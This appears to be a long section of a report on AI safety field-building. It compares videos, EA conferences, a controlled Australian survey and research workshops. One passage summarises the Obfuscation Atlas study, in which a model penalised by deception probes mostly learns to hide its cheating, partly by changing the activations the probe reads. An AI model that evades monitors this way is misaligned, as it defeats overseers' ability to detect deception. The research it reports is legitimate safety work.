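$V$ is the number of views, $L$ the length of the video in minutes, $w$ the average share of it that people watch, and $C$ the cost in dollars. The other three numbers are judgements. $Q_a$ is the value of the audience, where 1 is a random person in the world. $Q_f$ is how well the video conveys an important message, where 1 is an average Miles video. $Q_m$ is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

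If 100,000 people start a 15-minute video and watch a third of it on average, they watch 500,000 minutes in total. Suppose the audience gets a weight of 4, the message gets 0.5 because it comes across half as well as in a Miles video, and the evaluator's agreement with it gets 0.75 because they mostly agree. Multiplying the minutes by all three weights gives 750,000 adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, that is 150 adjusted minutes per dollar.

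Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produce between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch, or about 8 if spent promoting existing videos with YouTube advertisements. The wage and advertising figures are unadjusted, so part of the difference could come from the weights. But Mox, a venue in San Francisco, argued for a fellowship for video makers using a figure of about 120 unadjusted viewer minutes per dollar, 12 times what the wages would buy.

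The figures for single channels are much less reliable. Where creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched a third of each video. This is reasonable for AI in Context, whose first two videos averaged 29% and 35%, but probably far too high for long podcasts. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, reported that people watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts. He also found that the estimated viewing time for his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten.

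Miles had similar objections. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch had credited him with 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 per dollar before any weights. Miles replied that people had watched his channel for 773,130 hours, or 46 million minutes. He estimated another 97 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in funding, though he had asked an AI research tool to find the total. His figures give about 480 minutes per dollar, some 15 times the original estimate.

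The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The $1 million was meant to include the value of the time Miles had worked without pay. At that cost, his own viewing figures work out to about 144 minutes of viewing per dollar. Even this is too high if it counts all the minutes on Computerphile but none of the cost of running that channel. Costs are uncertain for other channels too. 80,000 Hours first put the cost of the AI 2027 video at $126,000, and later at about $160,000.

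The audience weights are even harder to defend. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4, largely because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox and at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. And, as Trazzi pointed out, Miles was for years almost the only AI safety YouTuber. The poll is good evidence that people around the field know Miles, but it doesn't show that his average viewer is three times as likely to become a researcher as a Rational Animations viewer.

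Chen also had an interest in the result, because his organisation, Manifund, had funded AI safety videos and was considering funding more. He and Abramovitch published their spreadsheet and encouraged readers to change the weights, so readers can easily check how much a ranking depends on the weights chosen.

### What a minute is worth

Counting minutes treats one person who watches for an hour the same as 30 people who watch for two minutes each. Michael Dickens, who commented on the estimates, thought this favoured long videos, because a viewer's first minute on a new subject probably matters far more than the hundredth. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, AI in Context had 36, Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5.

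Abramovitch conceded that later minutes are worth a little less. He said an hour-long video would need five or six million people to watch it before he preferred that to 100 million people watching two minutes. So he values an hour 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 times if every minute counted the same. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes watched. If watching for $m$ minutes is worth $\ln(1+m)$, an hour is worth less than four times as much as two minutes, which makes short clips look much better relative to long videos.

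Neither of them had measured what viewers gained, so their disagreement rests on intuition. The best curve also depends on the video's purpose. Two minutes may be enough to learn that some researchers worry about AI, but it is too little time to follow an unfamiliar argument about inner misalignment.

A few people have tried to measure effects directly. Trazzi pointed to Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video had 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails, far more than a collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI produced. The difference is probably because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to write. However, sending an email takes seconds and doesn't require understanding the subject.

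The Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people about whether they considered AI an existential risk after seeing its material. Its founder reports that 22% changed their minds and still held the new view when asked again later. This is better evidence than a view count, but a survey of opinions can't show whether people followed the argument or accepted the conclusion because a serious newspaper printed it.

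80,000 Hours says it doesn't know who watches AI in Context or whether the videos change what people do. It spent about 11 cents per hour of viewing on the first video and 39 cents on the second. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between one three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. At the low end of that range, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost about $35 with the first video and almost $120 with the second. 80,000 Hours says this would still compare well with its other work, but the estimate is extremely uncertain, and more data on views would not make it less so.

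80,000 Hours could run a small experiment to test what viewers retain from the video. It could recruit a few hundred people, show half of them the video and the other half something unrelated, and a month later ask everyone to explain how the customer-service chatbot might go wrong. That would cost far less than making another film.

### Whether content has to be very good

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) that making content is an unusually risky way to build the field. A few books, blogs and videos have had great influence, but most people who make content should expect to reach hardly anyone. In her experience, programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, so they are a safer choice for more people.

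Both parts of this claim are plausible. Anyone can watch the best video for free, so a second-best explanation of the same idea adds very little. A bootcamp has limited places, so a second-best one still teaches 20 people who could not get into the best. They also meet one another, and perhaps a researcher or two, even if the lectures are dull.

The first AI in Context video was good value only because it reached at least 180 times as many people as its makers expected. People watched for an average of about nine and a half minutes, so the expected 15,000 to 50,000 views would have produced between 2,400 and 7,900 hours of viewing, at a cost of $20 to $70 per hour. The ML4Good bootcamp spends about €1,500 on each participant, or roughly $20 an hour if participants work ten hours a day for eight days, and the work is much more demanding than watching a video. With the expected audience, the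 video would have been a poor use of money compared with the bootcamp.

A video's reach depends on more than its quality. The same team spent about as many staff hours and slightly more money on the second video, but it got less than a third of the views, even though people watched a larger share of it. The team thinks the subject was probably a major factor, since a BBC video about AI 2027 also did unusually well. Some of the first video's success may also have been luck, because creators have much less control over whether YouTube shows a video to ten million people than over how clear and accurate it is.

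A video can also matter without a large audience. Miles's best-known video had about 600,000 views in 2024, far fewer than either of AI in Context's first two, yet people near the field named him first. A clear explanation that a few thousand mathematics students watch could find more researchers than a hugely popular video. Bergal's advice is therefore more convincing for videos aimed at the general public than for a good text on a narrow subject that nobody else has explained.

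Her claim about programmes has weaker support. She describes it as a generalisation from anecdotes, and the career histories she collected come from people who went on to do work she admires, so they leave out anyone who attended a mediocre retreat and then chose a different career. To test the claim, a funder could compare the later careers of people who attended highly rated and poorly rated runs of the same programme. ML4Good would suit this test because it runs a dozen camps a year.

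### Misstated ideas and alienated audiences

Bergal concedes that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience or alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. Based on her overall impression of the field's history, she thinks the benefits have probably been much larger than the harm.

Even an idea as simple as specification gaming is easy to misstate. A presenter who says that the robot hand "wanted to trick" its trainers makes the story livelier but blames a malicious machine for a fault in the training. Viewers who believe this will look for the wrong solution, because they will worry about the robot's character and ignore how people score its behaviour.

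Matt Reardon thought the AI 2027 video did not make an argument. Another critic said it gave the impression that most AI experts accept the scenario's main assumptions, when many do not. Viewers can remember a vivid story about the future without being able to tell which steps are likely and which are guesses. The presenter of the third AI in Context video tries to do better by interviewing people who disagree about the book and saying where he disagrees with it himself.

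About 97% of the people who rated the AI 2027 video liked it, and AI in Context had gained nearly 200,000 subscribers from it by December 2025. Alienated viewers are harder to detect, because someone who finds a video alarmist will usually close it without commenting. Some commenters did accuse both of the first two videos of fear-mongering. Some viewers of the second also complained that it was too hard on Musk, while others thought it was too soft.

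The viewer-minute estimates would leave out most of this damage. Abramovitch's audience weight could in principle be negative for people it would be better not to reach, but he suggests ignoring that possibility. If a viewer watches ten minutes, decides that AI safety is science fiction and tells his colleagues so, his ten minutes still count toward the total. They may get more weight than the average viewer's if he manages a team of machine-learning engineers.

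A larger audience makes both problems worse. A BlueDot facilitator who explains something badly confuses about eight people and can correct the explanation at the next meeting. A video can also be corrected, but most people who saw the original will never see the correction.

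## Effective altruism conferences and a controlled survey of their effect

People interested in AI safety often arrange to meet researchers and ask them questions at EA Global and EAGx, two series of conferences for the effective altruism community. These meetings can clear up a wrong idea someone got from a video, whose maker they can rarely question. Both series also cover other subjects, and some attendees may work on global health or farm animal welfare.

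In 2023, two organisers of the Australian EAGx surveyed both attendees and non-attendees, which is rare in field-building. They found almost no difference in how the two groups changed over the next six months.

### Who gets in and what they do there

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global and funds and supports the local organisers who run EAGx. Its *10 years of EA Global* (2025) reports 24 EA Globals since 2015 and more than 18,000 attendees since 2018. Many people attend more than once, and the three EA Globals in 2024 had 2,870 attendances but only 2,294 different people. The Centre's *CEA is growing again* reports 2,943 people at EA Global in 2025 and another 3,238 at EAGx and similar conferences. It says EAGx grew by 20%, but its own counts work out to 13%.

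Both series select their attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that EA Global is mostly for people who know the movement's main ideas well and have acted on them, for instance by choosing a job or degree. EAGx is for people who know the ideas, want to learn what to do with them, and have some tie to the region. The organisers also admit some less committed people whose profession could make them useful to other attendees. Ruth would have a better chance at EAGx once she has finished BlueDot's course.

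*My personal story of rejection from EA Global* describes how someone who had devoted much of their life to effective altruism since 2010 was repeatedly rejected and felt pushed out of the community.

A conference lasts two or three days and includes talks and workshops. Ruth can watch many of the talks online later, so she should spend most of her time in one-to-one meetings. A week or two beforehand, she gets access to Swapcard, an app in which attendees describe their work and what they want to discuss. She looks through the profiles and asks people to meet her at a set time and place. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports 1,596 attendees and an estimated total of more than 10,000 meetings over one weekend. If two people took part in each, that is about 12 meetings per person.

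The Centre does not divide its attendance figures by cause, so it is hard to say how much of this is about AI safety. A former head of the Centre wanted EA Global's content to reflect expert opinion, and once guessed that experts gave 70 to 80% of the weight to existential risks and other long-term concerns. AI safety would have been only part of that share. People consulted for *Update on cause area focus working group* favoured replacing at least one EA Global with a conference on existential risk or AI risk, with an average answer of 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

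The Centre tried something similar in 2024, when it devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. It went back to covering all causes the next year, partly because most attendees said they would have come without the special focus. AI is still prominent at the conferences. More than 400 people filled the room for the closing session of London 2025, on how effective altruism relates to AI safety. At London 2026, MIT FutureTech (2026) met people from the UK government's AI institute and the research group Epoch, but also from the World Bank. Ruth would find plenty of people to talk to about AI safety if she chose her meetings well.

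### Connections, costs and stories

The Centre for Effective Altruism mainly measures the success of its conferences by the number of new connections attendees make. A connection is someone an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as help with a blog post. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* reports about 27,000 connections from the three EA Globals in 2024, or nine per attendee. After ticket sales and donations, each attendee cost the Centre about $1,300, so each connection cost roughly $140. EAGx attendees also made about nine connections each, but cost a net $580 per person, or $64 per connection.

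Venue costs explain much of the gap. Few buildings in cities like London and Boston can hold an EA Global, and their operators often require organisers to use their own expensive caterers. EAGx organisers can often use a university. The Centre presumably believes that meeting an experienced researcher is worth more than meeting another beginner, which a simple count of connections doesn't reflect. If every connection were equally valuable, the Centre should put all its money into EAGx.

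The Centre also asks attendees how likely they are to recommend the conference to a friend. London 2025 scored 9.07 out of 10, the highest of any EA Global. SEADS, a group of Swiss data analysts, examined the surveys from 2018 to 2020 and found that this score was usually more closely related to making connections and feeling welcome than to enjoying the talks. But SEADS's models explained only 13 to 21% of the variation in the scores, and a high score doesn't show whether someone found a job or just had a pleasant weekend.

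Three or four months after each conference, the Centre asks attendees what resulted from it, and 5 to 10% answer. After the 2024 Bay Area conference, one person reported meeting the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applying, and becoming a fellow. Another reported talking to people at safety organisations, applying for several jobs, and receiving an offer to be chief operating officer of a small field-building organisation.

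A member of the events team once scored stories like these, giving 50 points for starting a project, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, 10 for moving to a cause the movement favours, 5 for finding a collaborator, and 1 for meeting someone inspiring. He then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. For five EAGx conferences in late 2022, he put the cost at about $1,200 per point, which works out to about $24,000 for a job the attendee would not have found otherwise.

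The three best stories from an event accounted for between 20% and 55% of its points. One of the best came from an attendee in Singapore, who said that without the conference they would never have received funding for alignment research or dared to apply to MATS, which accepted them. He acknowledged that the high scores at the top of his scale produce some of this concentration. Still, it is plausible that a few people at a conference find jobs while many have interesting conversations.

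The adjustment for what would have happened anyway is the weak part, because it depends on attendees' guesses. When a forum user, utilistrutil, complained that an EA Global in San Francisco was extravagant, an organiser replied that he had heard from a colleague that someone would probably give up $5 million in donations for the contacts they had made at EAGxBoston. utilistrutil asked how many of these people would have got in touch without a conference. The organiser had no concrete data but was very confident that it was less than half.

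### The Australian survey

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh were on the committee that organised EAGxAustralia 2023 in Melbourne. They thought people who enjoyed a conference would tend to exaggerate its effect, so they wrote a survey that did not mention the conference. They asked people about their recent behaviour and current attitudes, then asked again six months later.

In the weeks before the conference, 65 attendees (23% of the total) answered the survey. Fodor and Tidmarsh recruited a control group of 69 people who did not attend, mainly through a mailing list and Facebook groups. About 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees who answered both times. Each received a sticker and could direct a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity. The evaluation cost about 10,000 Australian dollars, including roughly 100 hours of work.

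The survey had 21 questions. Four were about how many effective altruism events respondents had attended in the past six months, how many people in the community they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how important the movement's principles were in their lives. Eight were about how much priority the movement should give to different causes, including AI risk. Another eight were about when respondents had last done things like reading a book on effective altruism, volunteering, or applying for a grant or a job, with answers from 0 (never) to 5 (within the last day). The last was an open question about their plans for improving the world. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no consistent pattern in the answers to it and analysed only the other 20 questions.

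The two groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events on average, against 3.1 for non-attendees, and knew 12.9 people well enough to ask a favour, against 4.9. They had also volunteered and applied for jobs more recently, but donated less. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that more of the attendees were students and more of the non-attendees were professionals, but they did not ask people's ages.

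In a direct comparison after six months, differences that already existed would therefore have looked like effects of the conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh instead compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The following numbers are invented to show the method.

| Events attended in six months | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 6 | 8 | +2 |
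| Non-attendees | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 | +1 |

After the conference, the attendees in this example go to four more events than the non-attendees, but three of those four belong to the gap that existed before. Their own attendance rises by two, but attendance also rises by one among people who stayed at home, perhaps because local groups organised more events that year. If $A$ and $N$ are the averages for attendees and non-attendees, the estimated effect is

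$$(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}}) = (8-6)-(4-3) = 1.$$

The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption.

In the survey, neither group changed much. On 19 of the 20 measures, the difference between the two groups' changes could easily have been due to chance. On the other measure, donations, attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before and non-attendees gave 1,263 dollars less, a difference of 1,306 dollars. If the conference had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in 1,000.

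Fodor and Tidmarsh do not believe that the conference caused the difference. Their two surveys, around September and March, asked about donations in the past six months. Many Australians who donate once a year do so in June, when the tax year ends. Someone who gave 5,000 dollars every June would have reported 5,000 dollars in the first survey and nothing in the second. At least one person in the control group donated this way, and two other large donors in that group reported no donations in the second survey. Without those observations, the difference fell to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

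The tax-year explanation is very probably right, since missing a conference is unlikely to make people halve their donations. Even without that explanation, one unusual result among 20 is weak evidence, because there is about an 8% chance that at least one of 20 independent measures would produce a result this extreme.

### The missing connections

The answers about people's contacts are harder for the organisers to explain. Fodor and Tidmarsh's question about favours is nearly the same as the one the Centre uses to count connections. If EAGx attendees make about nine new connections, the average of 12.9 contacts should have risen to more than 20, unless they also lost touch with other people. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant rise.

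The sample was large enough to detect a change of that size. It showed a clear difference of eight contacts between attendees and non-attendees before the conference, and a change in the same people is usually easier to detect than a difference between two groups.

Attendees may use a lower standard just after a conference. One might feel comfortable asking a new acquaintance to read a blog post, but not think of that person when listing the people they know well. However, when the Centre repeated its own question three to eight months after some events in 2022, attendees gave about the same number as they had at the time. They may still count these people as connections when someone reminds them of the conference. If so, the Centre's figure of $64 per connection would be far less impressive, because many of those connections would be people attendees never contact.

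### Whether the survey could have found an effect

The survey could easily have missed a smaller effect. One commenter calculated that, with groups of 38 and 40 people, it had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on one of its scales if that difference existed. It would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance, the usual target for statistical power.

An approximate formula shows where these figures come from. If the true difference is $\delta$, people's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each group has $n$ members, then

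$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}-1.96\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. The commenter's figures imply a $\sigma$ of about 0.73. With 39 people per group, the difference of 0.2 is only 1.2 times as large as the typical error in measuring it, and the power is 23%. With 200 people per group it is 2.7 times as large.

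A difference of 0.2 could be worth having. It would mean, for example, that one attendee in five moved up a level, from having last volunteered some weeks ago to having done so in the past few days. But the survey could reliably detect only differences of almost half a point or more. Fodor and Tidmarsh similarly conclude that they can rule out effects of more than about 20% on most measures, which is half a point for volunteering, where attendees started at about 2.5. The survey is therefore decent evidence against a large change in the average attendee, but not against a modest one.

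Several commenters doubted the comparison between attendees and non-attendees. One argued that two groups this different would probably have changed in different ways without a conference. One of the two organisers replied that this could hide a large benefit only if attendees had been about to lose interest, non-attendees had not, and the conference had almost exactly cancelled the loss.

That could be true, because people are most likely to sign up for a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic, and enthusiasm tends to fade. If attendees would otherwise have drifted back towards their usual level of activity, the conference may have helped by keeping them as active as before. Another commenter thought such a decline was almost inevitable in a movement that was not growing, because the most active people can on average only become less active. The organiser accepted that this was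 a real weakness, but pointed out that if a conference renewed people's motivation for a few months, they should still have been more active in the six months after it than in the six months before. They weren't, so any boost was probably small or short.

A conference also cannot do much for people who already read widely, volunteer regularly and organise local events. One attendee, a molecular biologist, suggested that many such people were at the Melbourne conference. Australia has few other conferences within easy reach, so the most committed people go to this one. The conference may have mattered more to first-time attendees, but Fodor and Tidmarsh did not ask people whether it was their first.

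### The organisers' answer

The Centre's events team welcomed the survey but did not expect it to change their view of how conferences work. They said they mainly want attendees to find jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and that much of the value may come from a few cases. A survey of how often people listen to podcasts would not detect that value.

The objection is a good one. If the conference changes the career of one attendee in ten, the 38 respondents would include about four such people. If all four moved up two points on some scale and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.2 points, which the survey would probably not have detected. If the conference changes the career of only one attendee in 100, there is a 68% chance that it changed none of the 38 respondents' careers.

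A career change might not raise someone's engagement score. One commenter had once donated half his income, helped run a local group and written publicly about effective altruism. He later moved into biosecurity, which he thinks does more good than five times his old donations would. He was fully engaged in the movement before and after the move, so his score would barely have changed, even though this was the most important decision he made.

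Fodor and Tidmarsh had anticipated some of this. They agreed that their narrow set of questions probably underestimated the effect, and that a small minority might gain a great deal. But they thought it would be surprising if everything they measured stayed the same while most of what they did not measure improved substantially. They also warned against explaining away a result by citing benefits that nobody has observed.

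The events team admitted that they often cite changes in attitudes and behaviour as a benefit of conferences, and that they aim to increase donations and connections. The survey should make them less confident about these broad effects, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs. The only related questions with usable answers were about when people had last applied for a job or grant, so someone who applied and was rejected would have scored the same as someone who was hired.

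### What this means for AI safety

Only one of the 20 measures concerned AI, namely how much priority the movement should give to AI risk. Attendees did not change their answers significantly more than non-attendees. This is some evidence that a weekend of talks and meetings does not convert large numbers of people to AI safety, although the survey could have missed a few converts.

Fodor and Tidmarsh did not measure whether anyone understood AI safety better or started working on it. Someone who meets a mentor at an EAGx and gets a place on a research fellowship may be too busy six months later to volunteer, listen to podcasts or attend local events. Their engagement scores would then fall, even though the conference had done what its organisers hoped. The Melbourne result therefore cannot show whether conferences bring people into AI safety. Neither can the success stories, since an attendee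 might have found the same mentor by email.

### What the organisers have published since

In their reply, the events team said they had been evaluating their work more and hoped to publish the results soon. The Centre's reports from early 2026 have more figures than before, but no comparison with people who did not attend. One new measure is the number of people who recently took part in any of its programmes and now have a job it considers high-impact. This rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, although the Centre estimated the last part of the year after a problem with its data supplier. The count includes people who took online courses or joined student groups, so it cannot show how much the conferences contributed.

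The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) also reports that attendees of its 2025 conferences signed 151 pledges to give away 10% of their income and 205 trial pledges. Pledges are definite actions, unlike recommendation scores, but the Centre has not yet worked out how much credit it deserves for them and concedes it needs better evaluation in general. Its new head of evaluation, who started in January 2026, called the effect on careers and donations a top priority and said he was still learning.

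Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested an experiment in which organisers would admit half of about 60 borderline applicants by lottery. The lottery would remove the differences between the groups, but with about 30 people in each, the experiment would have even less statistical power than their survey. Borderline applicants also may not resemble the people who gain most, which is a problem for ML4Good's planned follow-up of rejected applicants too. A regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and below the admission line, would not need a lottery but would have the same problem.

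One of the two organisers preferred to follow people who were admitted to a conference but could not come, because they would resemble the attendees much more closely than people on a mailing list do. Melbourne had too few of them, so the Centre would need to combine those from several conferences over a few years.

The Centre has enough attendees for a much better survey. To finish with 200 people after 42% drop out, it would have to start with about 345. At the response rate in Melbourne, recruiting that many would take a conference of 1,500 people, slightly fewer than attended the London one in 2025. To make the survey useful for AI safety, the Centre would also have to ask people what work they do and check the answers against public profiles, as BlueDot did with its 2022 students.

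## Research conferences and workshops

At research conferences, AI safety researchers mostly discuss results with each other, whereas at EA Global, which people attend for many reasons, they may spend much of the weekend giving career advice. Research conferences can also get established scientists interested in AI safety, which the beginners' courses do not try to do. Newcomers can get criticism of their work there from people who might later supervise them.

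### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. Hardly anyone worked on AI safety at the time, and the institute wanted to identify promising research directions.

Shortly afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, along with a list of research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, both documents reflected much of the discussion at the conference and were drafted by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Daniel Dewey of Oxford. More than 5,000 people signed the letter, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook.

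Elon Musk attended the conference and promised $10 million for research. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced the gift on 15 January and said most of it would go to technical work. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The conference and the letter probably affected his decision, since he gave the money within weeks and cited the researchers who had signed the letter. He already knew about the subject, though, as an adviser to CSER.

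The institute then invited proposals for $6 million of the donation, according to Open Philanthropy, which also contributed funding. By August, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had chosen 37 teams to share $7 million. Each team received an average of about $189,000, perhaps enough to employ one junior researcher for two years.

It is less clear how many scientists changed fields. Two years later only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, so most members of the 37 teams probably treated safety as one project among several. This could still have been useful, because a professor with one safety project can supervise a student who wants to do more.

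The Future of Life Institute also says the conference and its letter inspired economists and business leaders to write an open letter about AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, now one of the speakers on Barak's Harvard course, led that effort. He already had ties to the institute as a member of its scientific advisory board.

In 2017 the institute held a private conference at Asilomar in California. The guests included Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who has long doubted that AI is likely to escape human control. The best-known result was the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements about how people should develop and use AI. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. It is useful to know that people who disagree about the danger can agree on this, but unlike the Puerto Rico grants, which paid people to do particular projects,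 the principles could be signed by researchers without changing their work.

### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

In February 2023, researchers from AI companies and universities invited 80 machine-learning researchers to a two-day workshop on alignment in San Francisco. Boaz Barak and Scott Niekum gave short talks there and have since taught the courses at Harvard and Massachusetts. Niekum spoke about how machines can learn what people want, which he was already studying, so the workshop can't have contributed much to his course. It may have influenced Barak's course more, though nobody seems to have asked him whether it did.

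FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, now runs the Alignment Workshop series. It often holds a workshop just before a large machine-learning conference, when many of the people it wants to attract are already making the trip. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports 149 participants in New Orleans before NeurIPS, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300. The latest workshop, in Seoul on 6 July 2026, had nearly 200 participants. ICML, which began in Seoul the same day, had over 20,000 in-person attendees, according to AIhub.

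Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. If the grant covered everything, the workshop cost about $1,100 per participant, slightly less than EA Global. In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events, outreach and other programmes. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records this as a single grant, so outsiders can't tell what one workshop now costs.

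A workshop lasts one or two days and consists of talks, discussion groups and private meetings. In Seoul everything was off the record by default, although speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*). A company researcher can therefore tell other attendees that a safety method failed without being quoted in the press.

Researchers can also present work months before a conference publishes it. In March 2026 Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind gave a short talk on the Obfuscation Atlas, one of many talks listed in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The study uses probes, like those in ARENA's second week, to detect signs of deception inside a model during training, and penalises the model when the probes detect any. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the results, which Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented there in July. With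 a heavier penalty, the model mostly learned to hide its cheating, sometimes by changing the internal activity that the probe reads. But at some settings it worked honestly where it would have cheated without the probe. ICML gave the paper an honourable mention among its outstanding papers. The London audience had four months to send objections, but there is no public record of whether anyone did or whether the paper improved as a result.

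*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the London workshop from the point of view of a former physicist on ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. The fellow was studying "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the model stops answering questions about a pathogen, it may have lost the knowledge or only learned not to reveal it. Asking more questions may not settle this, so the fellow wanted to look inside the model, where they could examine its activations, which change with every input, or its weights, which stay the same after training.

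A newcomer asked many people why most researchers preferred activations. Some replied by asking what exactly the newcomer was trying to find out, which was more useful than any direct answer. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Someone else suggested working together after the fellowship.

This is what a good supervisor does, and ARENA's exercises with known answers cannot replace it. But the newcomer wrote the account within weeks, when the collaboration was still a possibility. They had also arrived unusually well prepared, with a project and a question that experts could argue about. Someone who had only finished BlueDot's course would probably have got much less from the same conversations.

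### A first paper

Anyone can submit a paper to a workshop at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. Most workshops last a day, and each has its own organisers, who choose the subject, ask for papers and find reviewers. In 2026 ICML had workshops on mechanistic interpretability and on technical AI governance. ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* workshop invited papers on how to align AI with people whose values conflict.

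Suppose Ruth spends a part-time fellowship studying induction heads and finds that switching off three of them makes a small model worse at copying names. She could publish this in several ways.

| | Forum post | Conference workshop | Main conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges it | Any reader, after publication | Usually two or three reviewers | Usually three or more reviewers, and a senior researcher who weighs their reports |
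| Chance to reply | In public, at any time | Often none before the decision | In writing, before the decision |
| Time from deadline to presentation | None | About two months | About five months |
| Can she publish it elsewhere later? | Yes | Usually | Not as a new paper |

A workshop guarantees that someone reads the paper, whereas a forum post may get a detailed comment from the best person in the field or no comments at all. Ruth's reviewer might ask whether switching off three other heads does as much damage. If she has not checked, she can run the comparison and send a better paper to a main conference, because most workshops do not count as formal publication. AI Safety Tracker gives 8 May as the deadline for the 2026 interpretability workshop, which took place in July. The short wait also helps someone applying for fellowships that year.

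A workshop paper is a weaker signal than a conference paper. The main conferences usually reject around three-quarters of submissions, while workshops tend to accept a much larger share. Many workshops do not publish their acceptance rates, so an employer often cannot tell how hard it was to get in. Acceptance still shows that Ruth can finish a piece of research and write it up, which a course certificate does not. The Shibaura group whose workshop paper passed review has this evidence too.

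Established researchers use workshops too. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists six papers by its governance team at a single ICML workshop. One argues that governments may lose the option of governing AI if they wait too long. Another examines how far developers could escape limits on computing power by spreading a model's training across many places. Reviewers for these questions might be hard to find at the main conference, where most people work on algorithms. Technical safety papers no longer have this problem because the main conferences now accept many of them.

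Ruth would also present a poster and could talk to anyone who stopped to read it, including people who take on students. But she would first have to get to Seoul, and the organisers of ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* told people who hadn't heard back about travel funding to look for money elsewhere. Reviewers may accept a paper without knowing who wrote it, but its author still needs an employer, a fellowship or savings to pay the fare.

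### Two conferences in Paris

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. ICT4Peace, which took part, says the audience came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants sent either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide.

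The second conference was held over three days in February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. That is several times the attendance of the London Alignment Workshop a week later. Some of the 800 may not have been researchers, because people from campaign groups also gave talks.

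The conference covered much more than alignment. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms, with talks on trends in AI governance and an index of AI and human rights. DFKI, a German research centre, presented its work on safe AI and ran a workshop to encourage collaboration between disciplines. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* emphasises calls for international "red lines", limits that no developer should cross.

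This range suits someone who wants to write rules for AI and needs to know what lawyers, officials and engineers each consider possible. The newcomer with the unlearning project would have had to search harder here for someone who knew the difference between studying weights and activations. The conference also brings together people who worry about current harms and people who worry about losing control of AI, two groups that often attend separate meetings. The organisers would have to follow up with participants to find out whether the groups start working together.

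A large conference also makes smaller meetings easier to hold. In *Call for participation*, Pivato (2026) passed on an invitation to a free half-day workshop in Paris the day after the conference. The workshop was on social choice, the theory of combining people's preferences, which is also the first topic in Roth's course at Pennsylvania. The organisers gave out places mostly in order of application.

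### What anyone has measured

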